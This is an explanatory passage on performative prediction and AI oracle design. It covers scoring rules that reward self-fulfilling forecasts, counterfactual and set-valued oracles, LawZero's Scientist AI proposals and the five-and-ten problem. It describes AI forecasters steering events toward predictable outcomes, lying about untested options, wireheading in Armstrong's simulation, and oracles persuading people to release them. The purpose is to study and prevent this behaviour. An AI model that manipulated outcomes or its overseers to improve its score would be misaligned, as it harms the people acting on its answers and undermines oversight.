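The case k = 0.5 is the event with probability 0.3 + 0.5p from the discussion of truncated self-simulation, where deeper simulation brought the report closer to 0.6. A forecaster who minimises the Brier loss on this event reports 1, although the true probability is then 0.8.

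When k is 4/9 or higher, the best report is always 1. The gap between report and truth is largest at k = 4/9, about 0.22, and shrinks as k rises because the truth follows the report more closely. At k = 1 every report is a fixed point, but only 0 and 1 have zero loss. An honest report of 1/2 has the highest loss, 0.25.

As a question approaches pure self-confirmation, scoring for accuracy starts to favour a constant answer. Consider many such questions with k = 0.9 and fixed points spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who knows every fixed point and reports it honestly has an average loss of about 0.167, while one who knows nothing and always reports 1 has an average loss of only 0.05. On ordinary questions, where k = 0, always reporting 1 would give an average loss of 0.5. The constant forecaster has the lower average loss once k exceeds 2/3.

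A higher report can also lower the probability. If k = −0.5, the fixed point is still 0.6, but the best report is 0.575. The forecaster understates the probability to raise it to 0.6125.

### Why other scoring rules have the same problem

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true probability is the only report that maximises the expected score when reports don't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every such rule can give a wrong report a higher expected score than the only fixed point. They assume that the forecaster knows the response function f but the person paying does not.

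Each strictly proper scoring rule corresponds to a strictly convex function G, whose graph curves upwards. A forecaster who reports p when the true probability is q has an expected score equal to the height at q of the tangent to G at p. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so when q is fixed the forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting p = q. An honest forecaster's expected score is therefore G(p). Since G is strictly convex, it can't be constant, so some honest reports must have higher expected scores than others.

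The proof starts from the purely self-confirming case, in which every report is accurate. For any report strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.6, some other report has a higher expected score because G is strictly convex. The proof then weakens the feedback very slightly, so that 0.6 becomes the only fixed point. Expected scores change only a little, so the other report still has a higher expected score than 0.6, although it is no longer accurate.

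Oesterheld and colleagues also show that this is the normal case. For a smooth response function f drawn at random, under mild conditions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. The best report can be such a fixed point only if f is flat there or, for two outcomes, if G is lowest there. For the Brier loss, G is lowest at 1/2. If the fixed point in the example were 1/2 instead of 0.6, the forecaster would have no reason to move away from it as long as k was below 1/2.

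They then bound the error. For the Brier loss with two outcomes, the gap between the best report p and the resulting probability is at most L × |p − 1/2|, where L is the steepest slope of f, so it never exceeds L/2. If L is below 1, p is at most L/(1 − L) × |p − 1/2| from the fixed point. At k = 0.25, both bounds equal the actual errors, 0.0375 and 0.05. The gap reaches L/2 with the same slope and a fixed point of 5/6, where the best report is 1 and the resulting probability is 0.875.

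As L approaches 1, however, the second limit becomes useless. Oesterheld and colleagues use one construction in which f rises from 0.024 to 0.8 with slope 0.97 and then stays level, so the only fixed point is 0.8. The expected Brier loss is 0.16 for a report of 0.8 but only 0.024 for a report of 0. The report of 0 is almost accurate, but only because it lowers the event's probability to 0.024 from the 0.8 it would have at the fixed point.

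With several fixed points, the scoring rule can act as a selection rule. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a bank whose chance of suffering a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

after a newspaper reports p. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The Brier loss is 0.09 for an honest report of either 0.1 or 0.9, so these two tie. But the forecaster can do better by reporting 1, which makes the true probability 0.946 and the loss 0.054. No other report has a lower loss, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would announce a certain bank run and very nearly cause one.

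### Two outcomes and more than two

For a yes/no event, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule in which G grows exponentially, such as G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, which limits the gap between the best report and the true probability to at most L/K. In the running example with K = 50 and k = 0.5, the best report is 0.62 and the true probability becomes 0.61, whereas the Brier loss led to a report of 1.

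The drawback is that the rule penalizes some errors far more than others. With K = 50, the penalty for a small error is about 4,000 times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars in one range and a few cents in another, and they suspect that an AI model trained this way would predict poorly where the stakes are low. They prove that any rule that keeps the error small must have stakes that vary exponentially. The rule also still gives some fixed points higher scores than others. With the formula above, the highest fixed point scores best, so the newspaper would be led to predict a bank run with a probability of about 0.9.

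With three or more outcomes, even this solution is unavailable. If only f's steepest slope L is known, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below a certain minimum, which is roughly proportional to L when L is small.

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated typical errors by simulating 1,000 random linear response functions with five outcomes. They found the report with the best Brier score for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. The average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to putting one probability 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. Half of the distances were between 0.042 and 0.138. The report was on average 0.15 from the fixed point. The theoretical limits based on slope alone were too pessimistic by 0.40 on average, though with two outcomes the worst cases matched them for slopes up to 0.5. These are toy models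 with linear responses, so we can't infer from them how large a real economic forecaster's errors would be.

### Forecasts that retraining leaves alone

All these errors arise because the forecaster chooses the report with its effect in mind. A forecaster who treats the latest outcomes as given behaves differently. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called predictions that influence their targets "performative" and introduced the condition of performative stability. A forecast is stable if it scores at least as well as any other forecast would have on the outcomes it produced.

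At k = 0.25, the report 0.65 is not stable, because it makes the true probability 0.6125, and a report of 0.6125 would have scored better against that probability. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best report against a given probability is that probability. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a report p is therefore stable exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning p = f(p).

Retraining can find a fixed point. The forecaster learns from the outcomes what probability the last report produced, then publishes that probability as the next report. This applies f repeatedly, as truncated self-simulation did. Starting from 0.65, the reports move to 0.6125, then 0.603, and approach 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result for machine-learning models. Their result requires the data to respond weakly enough to the model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some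 other procedures also end at or near fixed points, including prediction markets in which each trader has little influence.

When there are several fixed points, the starting value determines which one is reached, as on the S-shaped curve. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than selecting a fixed point by its score, because the procedure then does not push the world towards a particular outcome.

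A real system may or may not exploit its influence on the data it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model and deploying it changes the data. The developers treat the data as fixed in each round, which leads towards stability. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways a model could still come to exploit its influence. For example, the model might search for the report with the best expected score, or developers might deploy many models and keep whichever scores best.

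Stability doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. When k = 1, a forecaster who always reports 1/2 is stable because the event then happens half the time. Perdomo uses such cases to prove that a forecast can pass every statistical test of calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. It can also have the highest loss of any available forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise describes settings in which methods for finding stable points converge on the worst possible model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it.

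### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A forecaster can often avoid the circularity by predicting what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No single figure is correct, because any forecast above 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent and any other forecast leaves it at 90. Repeated retraining would move the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecast of exactly 70 per cent has the best Brier score, but it leaves these patients without extra care.

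A conditional forecast gives a figure for each possible decision, such as 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. Both figures are correct whatever the forecaster says, so a question whose forecast could make itself true or false is replaced by two whose answers don't depend on the forecast. Climate projections for different levels of pollution work in the same way. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when this is possible. The forecast must influence the outcome only through the decision, and the decision and the outcome must not share a hidden cause. If all we know is which variables influence which, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

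But the forecaster may still have an incentive to lie. Suppose the hospital chooses whichever option has the lower predicted risk and then scores the forecast for that option. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital provides extra care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster claims that the risk with extra care is 95 per cent, the hospital withholds it, and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The forecast for the chosen option is correct, and nobody tests the false one. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if the decision can depend on the forecast in any way, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee correct forecasts even for the chosen option.

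One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for good results. The hospital could give it 1 for each survivor plus half of (1 − the Brier loss). The honest forecast then earns 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22 on average, and the lie earns 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555. This works because the accuracy bonus can't exceed 0.5, while the options differ by 0.7 in expected survival. The hospital must know a minimum for that difference in advance and be able to quantify what it wants. Hudson regards the second requirement as a serious obstacle in general.

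Boeken and colleagues' other remedy removes the reward for predictability by scoring only the error (p − q)² and leaving out q(1 − q). In the earlier example the error is (1 − k)²(p − 0.6)², so for every k below 1 the best report is 0.6. The person paying doesn't know q but can estimate the error without bias from repeated outcomes. If a fraction m of n outcomes are positive, the estimate is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

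If a report of 0.6 is correct and there are two outcomes, the estimate is 0.16 when both are positive, 0.36 when neither is and −0.24 when they differ. These cases have probabilities 0.36, 0.16 and 0.48, so the estimate averages zero, as it should for a correct report. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes under the same forecast, which a hospital has and an election forecaster usually doesn't. In the hospital example, the honest forecast and the lie about the untested option still tie because both have zero error. At k = 1, every report has zero error, so all reports tie.

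Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the hospital towards the more predictable option, because doing so raises everyone's score equally. Suppose one forecaster claims a 95 per cent risk with extra care and the other honestly says 20 per cent. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each option, so it provides the care, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.5625 worse than its rival on average. A forecaster who exaggerates the benefits of a bad option also loses to an honest rival once the hospital tries it.

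Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this contest the decision maker takes the best action, and that only zero-sum scoring achieves this. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, training on the zero-sum objective improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. Honesty about the options not taken is again only one of a forecaster's best replies, although very large lies about them can lower a forecaster's score.

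Conditional forecasts suit readers who control the decision, as the doctors do. They help less when the forecast works through the reactions of a crowd. "If a third of depositors withdraw their money, the bank will fail" may be correct whatever effect it has, but a depositor mostly wants to know whether the others will withdraw. Answering that requires an ordinary public forecast, with all its fixed points. (Some designs avoid the problem by scoring a forecast only when nobody has read it.)

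## Two oracle designs that take away the choice of answer

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. (A reflective oracle, by contrast, is an imaginary device that programs consult.) It can't send emails or move money, but people act on its answers. Rubi and Johannes, who worked on this problem in the SERI MATS mentoring programme, give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise, while a forecast of a fall leads people to sell and prices to fall. Both forecasts would be correct, so something other than accuracy must determine which one the oracle gives, and therefore what happens to the market.

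The designers could tell the oracle to pick the forecast that is better for humanity. They would then need to specify what is better for humanity, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by building an oracle instead of a system that acts. If they specify nothing, training may produce a rule they did not choose. Scoring for accuracy favours predictable outcomes, as with the forecaster who announced that a bank run was certain. Rubi and Johannes warn that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

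### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. With some small probability, a random device erases the answer. Nobody reads it, but an automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

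The oracle can earn a reward only if its answer is erased, in which case the answer cannot affect the outcome. This turns any question into an ordinary one, whose response function is constant at b, the outcome if nobody reads an answer, so the best answer is b. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world does not affect the oracle's reward.

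Armstrong and O'Rourke considered a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and some answer would persuade people to release it. Even then, giving that answer brings the oracle no reward, because people read it only after the oracle has received a reward of zero.

The drawback is that the published forecast describes what would happen if nobody published it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. With a published forecast, each company earns 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learns to answer 6, and if that forecast is published, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast that took account of its own effect would have been 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5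 = 10.5. The average error on erased forecasts fell to zero during training, but the error on published ones did not.

The design also limits what people can ask, because the automatic system must be able to check the answer after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer has been erased.

### Four oracles on one curve

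In 2019, Armstrong compared the counterfactual oracle with three others in a simulation. On each turn, the oracle outputs a number x between −5 and 5 and then observes an outcome y. Its penalty is (x − y)². The average outcome depends on x:

- up to −1, it is 2x + 2
- from −1 to 1, it is x + 1
- from 1 upward, it is −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3.

This curve has two fixed points, −2 and 4. The outcome varies randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of 0 for x up to −2.5, then 1 until x reaches 1, and x after that. Armstrong made one exception, a tiny region around 2.5 where the outcome always matches the forecast. This region represents wireheading, or getting a perfect score by cheating, for example by hacking the set-up or tricking people.

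The expected penalty is the squared gap between x and the average outcome, plus the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

| Output x | Average outcome | Squared gap | Variance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 (cheating) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

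Armstrong called the first oracle "deluded" because it doesn't account for its own influence. It starts from a random number and afterwards outputs the average of all outcomes so far. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 turns each, it settled at 4 in 69.3 per cent of runs and got stuck at −5, the lowest number it could output, in the other 30.7 per cent.

The slope of the curve explains both results. At −2 the slope is 2, so an output of −1.9 leads to an average outcome of −1.8, and an output of −2.1 leads to an average outcome of −2.2. Learning from these outcomes moves the oracle further from −2 in both cases. From above −2, its output rises towards 4, where the slope is −5/6. An output slightly above 4 leads to an average outcome slightly below 4, and vice versa, so the running average settles there. From below −2, the output falls until it reaches the limit. Three tenths of the starting range lies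 below −2, which is close to the share of runs that got stuck, although random variation can carry a run across −2 in its first few turns.

This oracle's penalty was lower while it was still learning than after it had settled. When it outputs 4, it is right on average, but the outcomes vary so much that the expected penalty is 16. When it outputs −5, it keeps observing −8, which it can't output.

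The low-bandwidth oracle can output only whole numbers from −5 to 5. It cycles through them for 1,000 turns, then sticks with the one that had the lowest average penalty. It chose −2 in 50.3 per cent of runs and −3 in 49.7 per cent. Both have an expected penalty of 1. The forecast −2 is a fixed point because it matches the average outcome, and its penalty comes from the variation around that average. When the oracle forecasts −3, the outcome is always −4, so the forecast is always wrong by 1. Whether the oracle settled on the fixed point therefore depended on chance during the trial period.

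Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed low-bandwidth oracles to keep dangerous answers off the permitted list. That works here because only whole numbers are permitted, which excludes 2.5. But the oracle still chooses among the permitted answers based on what happens after it gives them. The high-bandwidth oracle chooses the same way from 101 permitted answers, spaced 0.1 apart, which include both −2.5 and 2.5. The answer −2.5 has the lowest penalty without cheating, even though it is not a fixed point. After its trial period, this oracle output 2.5 on every turn.

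For the counterfactual oracle, each turn had a one in ten chance of an erasure, which replaced the published number with 0 and made the average outcome 1. The oracle learned only from those turns, and its output quickly converged to 1. Cheating by answering 2.5 gains it nothing, because that works only if people see the number. When people see the oracle's 1, the average outcome is 2. Its expected penalty as a forecast of that outcome is 2, which is lower than the deluded oracle's 9 or 16 but higher than the penalty at −2.

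Armstrong designed the curve to bring out these differences, so the percentages are not estimates of how often real systems would go wrong.

### When people ask again

The counterfactual oracle relies on nobody getting an answer after an erasure, but people who asked an important question will want to ask it again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes add that users might rephrase the question, with the same effect on training.

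Rubi and Johannes also describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what the price would be if nobody read its own forecast but people read the other's. If the forecasts are a and b, and f gives the price that results from the visible forecast, then a = f(b) and b = f(a). Both oracles reporting the same fixed point of f solves these equations, so there can again be several consistent answers. Rubi and Johannes conclude that only fixed points are stable. In this simple model, two different forecasts can also solve the equations, such as 0.9 and 0.1 for the lamp that lights with probability 1 − p.

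An oracle could instead forecast a world in which no oracles exist or could exist. Rubi and Johannes point out that nobody knows how to train such an oracle, since no question is ever resolved in that world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes the smaller change of erasing answers only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. People then never lose an answer, but the forecast depends on how well that model represents an erasure.

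### Reporting a set of probabilities

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) keeps the original question of what will happen once people have read the answer, but has the oracle report a set C of probabilities, such as all those from 0.3 to 0.6. Let f(C) be the event's probability after people read C. Declining to answer counts as reporting the empty set, and the event then has some baseline probability.

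Requiring only that f(C) belongs to C is too weak to be useful, because the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets this condition. The condition also doesn't single out a smallest set. If 0.1 and 0.9 would each be correct when announced, then the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet it, and neither contains the other.

Heitzig's stronger condition allows for people who hear C, narrow it down to some part of C and act on that. A set is strongly self-consistent if

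C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

This means that however people narrow the report down, the resulting probability is still in the report, and that every probability in the report would result from some way of narrowing it down.

Write F(C) for the right-hand side, so that the strongly self-consistent sets are the fixed points of F. A larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one and more besides. So if C contains D, then F(C) contains F(D). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that any rule with this property leaves at least one set unchanged, and that one of the unchanged sets lies inside all the others. (The general theorem covers any complete lattice, an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For sets, these are the union and the intersection.)

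For the proof, call a set C safe if F(C) lies inside C. The set of all probabilities is safe. Let L be the intersection of all safe sets.

1. L lies inside every safe set C, so F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this holds for every safe set, F(L) lies inside L.
2. Applying F to both sides, F(F(L)) lies inside F(L). So F(L) is safe, and L lies inside it.
3. L and F(L) therefore contain each other, so they are equal.
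4. Every fixed point of F is safe, so L lies inside all of them.

Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this does not require the response to be continuous. It also identifies the least fixed point, which Heitzig's oracle reports. There can be only one, because two least fixed points would each contain the other and so be the same set. The rule compares sets only by containment, so it favours neither high nor low probabilities. On an ordinary question, L contains just the correct probability. L always includes the baseline, because the empty set is a subset of every report. The least solution therefore can't be silence, although it was for the program that runs itself.

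For example, suppose the baseline is 0.3 and people respond to the highest probability in the report, so f(C) = 0.3 + 0.5 × the highest value in C. Suppose also that the oracle may report only intervals, so F(C) is rounded out to the smallest interval that contains all the responses. The first round starts from the empty set and gives 0.3 alone. Announcing 0.3 would make the probability 0.45, so the second round gives the interval from 0.3 to 0.45. The upper end then rises towards 0.6 in the same steps as truncated self-simulation with this response function, so the answer is the interval from 0.3 to 0.6.

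The lower end is the baseline, the probability if the oracle says nothing, and the upper end is the fixed point that repeated public forecasts would approach. Heitzig proves that the answer always runs from the baseline to such a fixed point if two conditions hold. The response to single probabilities must be continuous and never decrease as the announced probability rises, and the response to a set must stay within the range of responses to its individual members.

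Restricting the report to an interval gives up part of strong self-consistency. For example, the report includes 0.4, but no way of narrowing the report would make the probability 0.4. Without the restriction, the report would consist of 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, together with their limit, 0.6.

The width of the interval also doesn't measure the oracle's uncertainty. After people hear "0.3 to 0.6", the probability in this example is exactly 0.6, and an oracle given f could have calculated that. The design uses the less precise interval so that the oracle doesn't have to choose between possible answers.

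### Self-confirming and contrarian questions

On a pure self-confirming question with a baseline of 0.3, the least fixed point contains only 0.3, because the probability is 0.3 whether the oracle stays silent or announces 0.3. The counterfactual oracle also answers 0.3. This answer is correct, but a listener can't tell from it whether the event is an ordinary one with a 30 per cent chance or one for which 0.9 would have been just as correct.

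Heitzig also proposes an even-handed variant that reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set containing the baseline and every individual probability that would come true if announced. On the pure self-confirming question, this set is the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the listener can see that the question has no informative answer.

An oracle that reports sets can also answer when no single probability is correct. Suppose the lamp that lights exactly when the report is below 1/2 now responds to the highest value in the reported set, and stays dark if the oracle is silent. Silence leaves the lamp dark, so the first round gives 0. Announcing 0 lights the lamp, so the second round adds 1. No subset of these two values produces a new one, so the oracle reports that the probability is 0 or 1. An oracle limited to intervals reports the whole interval from 0 to 1.

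The two variants can give very different answers to less extreme questions. In one of Heitzig's examples, a startup's chance of success depends on what an oracle tells its founder and investors. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all come true, and the baseline is 0.4. The slope at 0.8 is above 1, so repeated forecasts that start near 0.8 move away from it, as they do from −2 on Armstrong's curve, and those that start from 0.4 fall towards 0.1. The least fixed point contains the probabilities from 0.1 to about 0.26 and some scattered values up to 0.4, but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The even-handed variant reports 0.1 to 0.9. Designers still have to choose between the variants, but they can do so before anyone asks a question.

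### Which world should the answer describe?

Heitzig objects to counterfactual oracles because they describe a world the asker is not in. The answer assumes that nobody reads it, and the asker knows even when asking that this will be false. If the event depends on what people believe, the prediction may not hold once someone has read it. For example, an investor might read that a company will earn 6 and then see it earn 7.8.

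But some askers want to know about that other world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want warnings that help them prevent the predicted harm. An engineer who asks whether a dam will fail needs to know what will happen if nobody repairs it. A forecast that already allowed for the repairs would be reassuring and correct, but it might leave the engineer with no reason to order them. For other questions, a known error may be acceptable if it means the oracle has no incentive to steer events through its answer.

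The two answers are also closer than one might expect from the dispute. In the example with a baseline of 0.3, the counterfactual oracle reports 0.3, which is the lower end of Heitzig's interval. That report raises the probability to 0.45, which is also in the interval. Neither design prevents the answer from influencing events, and Heitzig regards that influence as the reason to consult an oracle.

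The counterfactual oracle learns from real erasures, whereas Heitzig's oracle needs estimates of how people would respond to many sets that it never reports, and the outcome tests only the set it does report. Heitzig lists this as an open question. It also matters for safety, because if training biased those estimates, the least fixed point would be biased too.

### The Scientist AI proposals

The nonprofit LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to make predictions without having goals of its own. According to Heitzig, LawZero's earlier papers advise asking only counterfactual questions, the simplest of which assume that the answer is deleted. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead propose asking for the probability of an event if the system were to output q, for various values of q. Each reply gives one value of the response function f. These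 questions cover answers that people do read, so Heitzig's objection to deleted answers doesn't apply. They concede that ensuring accurate replies to such questions is an open problem. If several values of q are consistent, they suggest picking, for instance, the one that "commits the least about the future".

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two components. A trained Predictor computes f(q), its estimate of what would happen if the system published q. For each q, this is an ordinary question. A separate program, the Scaffold, then searches for a q such that q = f(q). If there are several, the Scaffold chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower risk of harm. If there are none, it can publish a q that comes close or withhold the answer. The effects of publishing never feed back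 into the training run that produced the Predictor, though a later run may include them as ordinary data.

Bengio and colleagues therefore keep the choice of answer but move it from the trained network into code that people can inspect. Heitzig suggests the least fixed point as a criterion for making this choice, but notes that his rule produces a set, while the Scaffold publishes one output.

The newspaper report on the bank shows how much the rule matters. Its fixed points were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.7 if the newspaper prints nothing, and that readers' response to an interval falls within the range of their responses to the single values in it.

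| Rule | Report | Chance of a run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Best Brier score | 1 | 0.946 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.7 | 0.718 |
| Fixed point with the lowest risk of a run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Least fixed point, intervals only | 0.7 to 0.9 | between 0.718 and 0.9 |
| Even-handed variant, intervals only | 0.1 to 0.9 | between 0.1 and 0.9 |

Here, Heitzig's least fixed point makes a run more likely, although a correct forecast of 0.1 was available and would probably have saved the bank. A rule that leaves the oracle no choice can therefore still do harm. The rule that picks 0.1 does better, but it is designed to steer events and depends on someone having defined harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues leave that definition to people and call it a very difficult normative question.

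Bengio and colleagues also try to ensure that training gives the Predictor no preference among outcomes. To do this, they define consequence-invariance, which roughly means that if two possible futures share the same past and were equally likely from the start, swapping them must leave the predictions unchanged apart from the swapped labels. They point out that a predictor that gives every question the same probability satisfies this condition, so it is another condition with trivial solutions. The training objective rules these out because its only minimiser is the predictor that reports the correct probabilities given a fixed set of data and the starting assumptions.

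Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a self-confirming question repeats. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step right or left each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the counter towards 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Consequence-invariance rules this out because it requires the forecasts at n and −n to add up to 1, which makes the forecast at 0 exactly 1/2. It doesn't rule out steering the counter back towards 0, since that behaviour is the same on both sides of 0. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it. They acknowledge that even this requirement is hard to verify from a system's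 outputs.

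## Agents whose forecast of their own action decides the action

An oracle's forecast affects events only through the people who read it. If a predictor can also act, its forecast of its own next action may affect that action directly. For example, suppose a robot can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and its arm reaches for whichever one it predicts it will take. The response function is the identity, f(a) = a. Either forecast would be accurate if the robot made it, so accuracy gives the robot no reason to prefer one over the other.

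Suppose the robot always predicts that it will take the 5. After 1,000 rounds it has made 1,000 correct forecasts and collected $5,000, half of what it could have had. Further training for accuracy would change nothing, because there are no errors to correct. Predicting a probability doesn't help, because if the robot predicts that it will take the 10 with probability p, and the arm then does so with probability p, every p is correct. The robot collects an average of 5 + 5p dollars per round, but accuracy alone doesn't favor a higher p.

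*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post, argues that an agent that models its own thoughts well enough in effect decides by predicting its decision. It concludes that akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, should not exist in people who can predict themselves well. One commenter objected that people can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. Someone who predicts that they will stay in bed another morning, and then does, has made an accurate forecast. The reply was that a correct decision algorithm would by definition choose the best action, so predicting its choice would lead to that action. That is true, but the algorithm still needs a way to tell which action is best, and the forecast doesn't provide one.

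### A proof that the 10 is worth nothing

The obvious improvement is an agent that works out what each action would earn. If the agent can also reason about itself, this can fail in a surprising way, known as the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that knows its own code and the code of its world, in which it receives whichever bill it takes. For a limited time, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form

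"if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of a statement in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the 5, even though the 5 is worth 5 and the 10 is worth 10. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent can find in time.
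2. The agent finds it and, since 5 is greater than 0, takes the 5.
3. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half of S is true as well. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. This conditional follows from the agent's code and is itself provable.
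6. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Everything the agent proves is true. It can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10", which follows from the world's code. Since it can't get both 0 and 10, the two conditionals about the 10 together imply that it doesn't take the 10. So, given the world's code, S is equivalent to "I will take the 5". (The other statements with x greater than y imply that the agent takes neither bill, so a sound proof system can't prove them.) Although it was meant to compare payoffs, the agent in effect takes the 5 if it can prove that it will take the 5, like the program that outputs yes if it can prove that it outputs yes.

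More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because an agent that stops searching early takes the 10 by default, while one that searches longer finds the proof and takes the 5.

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. It usually evaluates an action by conditioning on it, which means dividing by the action's probability. If the agent is certain it will take the 5, the probability of taking the 10 is zero, and the calculation for the 10 gives 0/0.

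People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the 10 may find it hard to imagine taking the 5, and may conclude that she would do so only if she were blind. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this absurd prediction is harmless because it only makes the worse option look bad. Their agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, and so takes the worse one.

### Repairs and their costs

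In the design above, the agent takes the 10 by default and takes the 5 only if it finds a proof. An agent that treats both actions the same way could look for any proof about what they earn, try short proofs first, and take whichever bill the first proof shows to be worth more. In this simple world the genuine proof is very short, so the agent takes the 10. But its choice now depends on how easy the world is to analyse. Spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If someone rewrote the world's code in an equivalent but convoluted form, the agent might find a spurious proof first.

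Another suggestion is that a real agent is never certain of its own action, because its hardware could fail. This uncertainty avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate. Suppose the robot expects to take the 5 unless a fault sends its arm to the 10, which would also cause $50 of damage. The robot expects to lose $40 conditional on taking the 10, so it takes the 5. The estimate is accurate, because the robot takes the 10 only when there is a fault. Uncertainty about the situation may not help either. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still apply in that case.

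A more robust repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with at least a small probability. If the robot picks a bill at random in 1 per cent of rounds, it soon observes that the 10 is worth 10. But it takes the wrong bill in half of those rounds, which costs an average of 2.5 cents per round.

The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should take a different action whenever it is too sure of the one it will take. This makes the response function contrarian near 0 and 1, so the robot can no longer be right by being certain that it will take the 5.

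Exploration also has a less obvious drawback, because an action may have different consequences when it is unpredictable. Demski and Garrabrant describe a job applicant who wants to be a security guard and whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or regards it as an anomaly. But an agent that learned from this to steal as a policy would not get the job.

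### Choosing the best fixed point

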